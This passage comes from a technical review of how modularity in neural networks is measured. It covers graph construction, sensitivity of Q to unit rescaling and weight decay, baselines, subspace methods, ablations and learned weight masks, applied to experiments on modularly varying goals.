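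In the digit test, the last ten epochs on $x+y$ made the final goals equal, but any effect of switching could have faded during those epochs. Parter and colleagues evolved logic circuits under varying goals, then fixed the goal. The circuits' readiness to adapt fell sharply within a few tens of generations if there was even slight selection for smaller circuits. That is only a few of the 20-generation intervals between goal switches in Kashtan and Alon's experiments.

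## How the choice of modularity measure changes the verdict

Two experimenters could measure identical trained networks and disagree about whether they are modular. To score a network, an experimenter turns it into a graph, searches for the best division of the graph into modules, and compares the result with a baseline. Choices made in these steps can shift the score by more than the differences Chen and Murata found between switching and fixed goals.

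### From a network to a graph

The nodes of the graph are usually units, or channels in a convolutional network. The links between them can come from weights, activations or derivatives.

Weights are the simplest source of connection strengths. In a fully connected layer, the strength of a connection is the absolute value of one weight. In a convolutional layer, many weights join the same two channels, so the experimenter has to combine them. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, add up their absolute values, whereas Chen and Murata use their variance. If all nine weights in a three-by-three filter are 0.5, the absolute values add up to 4.5 but the variance is zero, so the same connection counts as strong by one method and absent by the other. Weights also don't show whether the network uses a connection. For example, a ReLU unit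 that is never active still has weights, so its connections are still counted.

Activations show which units vary together across examples, but this correlation can come from the data instead of the network. If objects tend to appear in both halves of the retina at once, the left and right detectors will be correlated even if no connection joins them.

*Clustering units in neural networks* uses derivatives, which show how a small change in one place affects another, to measure the similarity of hidden units in two ways. Two units are similar by an upstream measure if they respond to the same inputs, and by a downstream measure if they affect the same outputs. The paper applied four measures of each kind to 249 networks trained on handwritten digits. The upstream measures produced largely similar groupings of units, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common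 with the downstream ones. Training reduced this difference only slightly.

The retina task shows why upstream and downstream measures can differ. Suppose one hidden unit holds $L$, another holds $R$, and the output depends on $L+R-\theta$. The two units respond to different pixels, so an upstream measure separates them. But a small increase in either unit changes the output by the same amount, so a downstream measure groups them. In a network with a single linear output, the normalised version of this downstream measure gives a similarity of 1 to every pair of units in the last hidden layer that affect the output. The highest possible Q is then 0, however well the network separates left from right. The modules that Kashtan and Alon described are therefore easier to find with an upstream measure.

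### Changing the scale of one unit

Scores based on weights have a further problem, which a network with two inputs and two hidden units can show. Each input connects to its own hidden unit with weight 1 and to the other with weight $w$. If $x_1$ and $h_1$ form one module and $x_2$ and $h_2$ the other, the modularity score is

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+w}-\frac12$$

Béna and Goodman derive an equivalent formula for two dense modules, where $w$ is the fraction of possible between-module links that are present. With $w=0.5$, Q is 0.167.

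Now multiply the incoming weights and bias of $h_1$ by 4, and divide its outgoing weights by 4. A ReLU unit with four times the input gives four times the output, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase. The network computes exactly the same function, but its weights are different:

| | To $h_1$, before | To $h_2$, before | To $h_1$, after | To $h_2$, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
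| From $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Two thirds of the connection weight still lies inside the modules, but the module containing $h_1$ now accounts for 70 per cent of the total in the chance term, up from half. The share expected by chance therefore rises from 0.5 to $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, and Q falls to 0.087. No other division of these four units scores higher.

The fall of 0.080 is more than twice the largest difference that Chen and Murata found between switching and fixed goals, which was 0.035. For a general scaling factor $c$, the score in this example is

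$$Q=\frac16-\frac29\left(\frac{c-1}{c+1}\right)^2$$

Rescaling by a factor of only 1.8 lowers Q by 0.018, about the size of their airplane-and-truck difference. A factor of 1.34 lowers it by 0.0046, the difference that remained when the control also had a weight penalty. Their network had 195 channels, and random differences in scale would partly average out across that many. But the comparison shows that small differences in Q can arise without any difference in what the networks compute.

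Whether the rescaling raises or lowers Q depends on which layers the score covers. Suppose two outputs connect to the hidden units in the same pattern, and the score covers both layers. Before the rescaling, the best division keeps each input with its own hidden unit and output, and Q is 0.167. Afterwards, this division scores 0.138. The best division now puts both inputs with $h_1$ and both outputs with $h_2$, and scores 0.185, so Q rises even though the modules no longer separate the two inputs.

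Rescaling can also raise Q within a single layer. Suppose that $h_1$ takes input only from $x_1$, $h_2$ only from $x_2$, and a third unit from both, all with weight 1. The maximum Q is 0.22. Dividing the third unit's incoming weights by 4 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 4 raises the maximum to 0.395, because the third unit's links in this layer are weaker, even though its influence on the output is the same.

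### Weight decay and normalisation

An L2 penalty on both layers limits this problem by fixing each unit's scale. Among rescaled versions of a unit that compute the same function, the penalty is lowest when the squared incoming weights and the squared outgoing weights have equal sums. In the two-unit example, if the outgoing weights of $h_1$ are also 1 and 0.5, its squared weights add up to 2.5 before the rescaling and about 20 after it.

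Without a penalty, training leaves the scale largely unchanged. Let $D$ be the sum of a ReLU unit's squared incoming weights, including its bias, minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Because rescaling the unit doesn't change the error, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $D$ constant. A penalty that multiplies all these weights by 0.99 after every epoch multiplies $D$ by about 0.98, so $D$ halves roughly every 34 epochs. Over the 600 epochs of Chen and Murata's experiment, such a penalty would remove nearly all of $D$. Their switching networks had the penalty on the convolutional filters and their original controls did not, so the two groups may have differed in the scale of their units as well as in their goals.

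Weights can also be normalised during scoring. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* rescales each unit's incoming weights so that their squares sum to 1 before looking for clusters. In the example, this brings Q for the first layer back to 0.167, but in the next layer the connections from $h_1$ are still too weak compared with those from $h_2$. The cosine similarity between the incoming weights of the two outputs is 0.8 before the change of scale and 0.94 after it, so the outputs look more alike than they are. A better method works through the network layer by layer and multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by the same number it divides the incoming weights by.

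Batch normalisation standardises each unit's input during training, so the scale of the incoming weights does not affect the output. Hod and colleagues therefore multiply the weights by the factor that batch normalisation applies. This cancels the arbitrary scale in the incoming weights, although smaller outgoing weights can still offset a larger gain in the normalisation layer.

Some scores are unaffected by scaling up a unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights to match. Kashtan and Alon counted connections, and correlations between activations do not change when a unit's activity grows by a constant factor. The normalised measures in *Clustering units in neural networks* are also unaffected, but normalising made little difference overall to which units the paper grouped together, possibly because every network in the study had at least a mild L2 penalty. With tanh or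 sigmoid units, the weights can't be traded off exactly in this way, because rescaling changes the function.

### Searching for the best partition

Finding the division of a network into modules with the highest Q is NP-complete, and checking every division would take far too long, so researchers use approximate searches. A poor search gives a Q that is too low. *Clustering units in neural networks* first splits the units with a spectral method, using eigenvectors of the graph's matrix, and then moves single units between modules at random, sometimes accepting a slightly worse division. Both stages mattered for the result. An experimenter should run the same search from several starting points for every network, because a search that fails more often in one condition would create a false difference between conditions.

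Some methods also require choosing the number of modules in advance. Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for their smaller networks and 32 for the largest, and got similar results when they repeated some experiments with 8 and 12. On the retina task, using 16 clusters would split a two-module solution into 16 parts.

Even a perfect search can find modules that have nothing to do with the subgoals. In a network with four layers of equal size, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer with weight 1, left and right are completely mixed. If the first two layers form one module and the last two form another, two thirds of the connections lie inside modules, compared with one half expected by chance. Q is therefore 0.167, the same as in the two-unit example, where the modules did match the inputs.

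The chance term in Q assumes that any two units could be connected, but a feedforward network connects only neighbouring layers, so dividing the network by depth scores better than chance. This could partly explain the 0.14 that Chen and Murata found in untrained networks. An experimenter should look at the modules before interpreting Q, as Clune and colleagues did when they checked whether the left and right pixels were on different sides.

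### Untrained, shuffled and fixed-goal baselines

A baseline gives the score that a network would get without the effect under study. The three common ones answer different questions.

Comparing trained networks with untrained ones shows whether training increases modularity at all. *Clustering units in neural networks* used 500 untrained networks and found that much of the agreement among its downstream measures was already present before training. That agreement therefore comes largely from the architecture or the measures, and is weak evidence of what the networks learned. The comparison does not show whether a higher Q comes from grouping the strong weights or just from making the weights more uneven.

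*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) compares pruned networks with copies whose weights have been shuffled within each layer. One kind of shuffle moves all the weights, including the zeros, and the other moves only the non-zero weights among the connections that survived pruning. If a network is more modular than the first kind of copy but not the second, its modularity comes from which connections survived, not from the strengths of the remaining weights.

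Shuffling has little power in very small networks. The two-unit example has only four weights, two of 1 and two of 0.5. There are six ways to arrange them, and two of these have a best Q of 0.167, so a third of the shuffles are as modular as the original. Retina networks have more weights, but with fewer than twenty units a real grouping can still be hard to tell from chance.

Neither baseline shows whether switching goals affects modularity. To test that, the experimenter should compare the switching networks with fixed-goal networks that match them in accuracy and weight size. Accuracy should match because Q can change as a network learns, and switching usually slows learning. Saving the weights throughout training lets the experimenter compare networks at the same accuracy, even if they reached it at different times.

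Multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves Q unchanged, so their average size matters less than how the weight is distributed over units and layers. If the weights in one layer grow faster than in the others, that layer dominates the score. Rebalancing the units before scoring and reporting Q separately for each layer would remove most of this distortion. Adding a comparison between each network and shuffled copies of itself would show whether switching goals changes how the weights are arranged or only how uneven they are.

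### Measures that gave opposite answers

The team that tried to replicate the retina result in 2022 found that a measure based on the norms of weight matrices and one based on derivatives gave very different results. One could show statistically significant modularity in a network where the other showed none. They suggested training a simple network on the retina task, applying all the candidate measures to it and comparing the modules by eye. They also suggested building networks designed to exploit a particular measure and score highly on it. The rescaled and four-layer networks above do this for Q.

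Filan's work on trained networks has a similar history. It used the normalised cut, which adds up the share of each cluster's connection weight that leads outside the cluster, so a lower value means clearer clusters. Filan reports that trained image networks are usually easier to divide by this measure than untrained ones, and often easier than shuffled copies. But the 2022 team wrote that, according to Filan, a repeat of the experiments with a different measure had found no more modularity than expected by chance. They gave no details of that measure. The thesis, published two years later, keeps the original conclusion.

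The normalised cut has the same problem with scale as Q. In the two-unit example, rescaling raises it from 0.67 to 0.79, so the clusters look less clear even though the function is the same. The disagreement about trained networks could therefore come from how each measure treats uneven weights, but too little is known about the repeat to tell.

Filan also looked for kinds of data that lead to clearer clusters, including pictures made of two halves. The results were ambiguous, and no simple theory predicted them. This matters for the retina and digit tasks because their pictures also have two separate halves, which might be expected to produce modules even without switching goals.

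More recently, Golechha, Cope and Schoots found that pretrained models are highly unclusterable, and added a term to the training loss to encourage clusters that don't interact. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of Filan's, but differences in the networks or in the standard for a cluster could explain the disagreement.

The effect of an L2 penalty also differs between studies. *Clustering units in neural networks* predicted that the penalty would hardly affect modularity, because it does not favour separate units over rotated ones, but it raised Q. By contrast, the networks of Qian and colleagues remained mixed under additive noise, which acts as an L2 penalty. The two studies differ in both task and measure. The first clustered digit-recognition units by their activity and derivatives, while the second clustered weights on a task with four independent parts. An experimenter who changes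 both the penalty and the measure cannot tell which one changed the result.

### Modules in combinations of units

All the scores so far assign whole units to modules. Saha and colleagues argue that this assumption makes networks look less modular than they are. They look for a matrix $T$ that turns the activity $h$ of a layer into three separate parts:

$$Th=(z_A,\,z_B,\,z_{\mathrm{rest}})$$

$z_A$ should carry what task A needs, $z_B$ what task B needs, and $z_{\mathrm{rest}}$ everything else. In the strictest version of the test, $T$ may only reorder the units, so each part is a group of units. A looser version allows rotations, and the loosest allows any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions far more than others. Once $T$ is found, the test sets one part to zero at every time step, converts the activity back with $T^{-1}$, and measures the damage to both tasks.

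They tested recurrent networks on two tasks from the 20-task set that share no computations: responding opposite to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two. Their index is higher when each removal damages one task and spares the other:

| Parts removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by their activity in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
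| Subspaces from any suitable invertible matrix | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A better search for groups of units raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08. So the verdict on this network changes from "no modules" to "a clear double dissociation" when the measure allows combinations of units. Softplus networks still had a higher index at every level, so this change doesn't show that tanh networks are as modular as softplus networks.

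Saha and colleagues report similar separations in vision models, between the content and style of pictures, and in language models, between grammar and meaning. They tested these subspaces by checking whether similar items lay close together, without removing anything, so this is weaker evidence about function than the results from recurrent networks.

The looser measures could change the result of a switching experiment. The mixed retina units $L+R$ and $L-R+1$ give a low Q, but a suitable matrix recovers $L$ and $R$ from them exactly. Similarly, varying $a$ and $b$ in $ax+by$ forces a digit network to represent both digits, though not in separate units. Switching could therefore increase subspace modularity without raising Q. Joint training could do the same, so the experiment needs a joint-training control.

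Searching over so many matrices also makes it easier to find a separation. Saha and colleagues test on new examples, which guards against fitting noise but doesn't show how much separation an ordinary network would have. Running the same search on fixed-goal networks would measure that baseline. The tasks Saha and colleagues use share no subgoals, so a switching experiment with shared subgoals would have to look for subspaces that several goals use.

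### Removing units

The most direct functional test is to remove units. Hod and colleagues removed each cluster in turn and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They matched the sizes because removing a larger group usually does more damage.

Some clusters were unusually important, but the typical cluster was not always unusually important. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 and clustered by the weights of the whole network, the statistic for unusually important clusters was 1.50, compared with about 0.98 by chance. The measure for the typical cluster was 0.68, where 1 means as much damage as removing a random group. The same removals therefore support either verdict, depending on which statistic is used. The clusters also rarely specialised in particular image classes, although a single picture could often excite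 most units in a cluster. If this holds for Chen and Murata's networks, their modules need not correspond to classes such as airplanes or trucks.

On the retina task, tests that remove part of a network can miss modules that exist. Suppose a perfectly modular network performs AND, and the experimenter tests its ability to recognise left objects using only pictures that have an object on the right. The correct answer is then "true" whenever $L$ is 1. Setting the right detector to zero makes the network answer "false" every time, so it seems to have lost the ability to recognise left objects too. Under OR, the equivalent test uses pictures with no object on the right, and removing the right detector does no harm. The test therefore finds a double dissociation under OR but not under AND, even though the two detectors are the same.

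A better procedure replaces a detector's activity with its activity on another picture with the same answer for that half. Under AND, the right detector's activity then still indicates an object, so the test measures only the left side.

### Learned weight masks

Removing units cannot separate two functions that use the same units but different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore search for the weights that a function needs. They freeze the trained network and give every weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. Gradient descent then adjusts these probabilities to preserve the chosen function, while a penalty lowers them for weights the function doesn't need. At the end, the method either keeps each weight unchanged or removes it, so it cannot create a new function by resizing weights. Removing a weight also has the same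 effect whatever the scale of the unit, which avoids the problem with Q.

To check whether a function depends on its own separate weights, the experimenter inverts the mask, removing exactly the weights that the mask had kept. If the weights are separate, the network can no longer perform that function but can still perform the others.

In one task, the networks had to add or multiply two-digit numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations and a cue indicating which to perform. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers, so the networks specialised to some extent. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

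Another task was to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned addition twice, although a single adder could have computed both sums. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for the first sum from a feedforward network, accuracy fell to 20 per cent on that sum but remained at 94 per cent on the other. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the accuracies were 2 and 100 per cent. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are.

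Modularly varying goals are supposed to produce parts that several goals reuse, so separate weights for separate functions are not enough. The double-addition networks also developed separate weights without switching goals, probably because their inputs and outputs were separate. The left and right objects in the retina task also have separate inputs, so a network trained on a fixed goal might already keep them apart in its early layers.

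In a switching experiment, one mask could preserve only the ability to recognise left objects, and another only the ability to recognise right objects. The experimenter would train both masks after a block of AND and again after a block of OR. If the left mask selects the same weights both times, and the right mask selects different weights from the left, the network has reused a left detector. Masks for the whole AND and OR goals would be less useful, because a network without a task cue normally performs only the current goal.

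A large network contains so many subsets of weights that training a mask might select one that computes a function the network was not using. Training masks on untrained and fixed-goal networks would show how often this happens.

### Replacing half of the input

The experimenter can also replace one half of the picture and record which units change. The digit test did this, but its score could make a mixed layer look more modular than a separate one. A score for each unit avoids that problem. Let $V_i^{\mathrm{left}}$ be the average squared change in unit $i$ when a new left half replaces the old one, and define $V_i^{\mathrm{right}}$ in the same way. The unit's selectivity is

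$$s_i=\frac{\left|V_i^{\mathrm{left}}-V_i^{\mathrm{right}}\right|}{V_i^{\mathrm{left}}+V_i^{\mathrm{right}}}$$

If the two digits vary equally, a unit that holds $x$ has a selectivity of 1, one that holds $x+y$ has 0, and one that holds $x+0.5y$ has 0.6. Adding a constant to a unit's activation or rescaling it doesn't change its selectivity. Units whose activation never changes have no score, and an experimenter should report how many there are. In a convolutional network, the comparison has to focus on later layers that receive input from both halves.

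High selectivity doesn't mean that the network has a module for each half, since all the selective units might respond to the left half. Béna and Goodman's score for two modules accounts for this by measuring how much more strongly each module is linked to one digit than to the other, then taking half the difference between the two modules. The score is 1 if the modules specialise completely in different digits and 0 if they specialise equally in the same digit. In their experiments, several measures of specialisation gave qualitatively similar results, so functional measures can agree when the task and the candidate modules are well defined.

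Replacing inputs shows only what each unit responds to. A unit may respond to the left half of the input without affecting the answer, so the experimenter also needs to remove units or weights to show that the network uses them.

### Matching measures to the five claims

No single measure can test all five claims of the original work.

| Claim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Varying goals increase modularity | Q on rebalanced weights, compared with matched fixed-goal networks |
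| Modules match the subgoals | Replacement of input halves together with removal of units, subspaces or weights |
| Networks adapt faster after a switch | Number of gradient steps needed to reach a set accuracy |
| Modularity decays when switching stops | The same modularity measure, repeated after the last switch |
| Unrelated goals have no such effect | A measure that does not depend on knowing the subgoals, such as Q |

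Functional tests can also support the claim that switching goals increases modularity, if the experimenter runs them on fixed-goal networks too. When a network adapts quickly after a switch, weight masks can show whether it kept its old detectors or quickly built new ones, which the number of training steps cannot show.

Weight penalties complicate the decay claim. If a penalty continues after the last switch, it keeps rescaling the units, and Q can drift even though the network computes the same function. Rebalancing the weights before every measurement removes this drift.

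Unrelated goals may have no left and right subgoals, so comparing them with related goals requires Q or another general measure. If both sets of goals use the same pictures, replacing half of the input can still show whether any kind of switching makes units favour one side.
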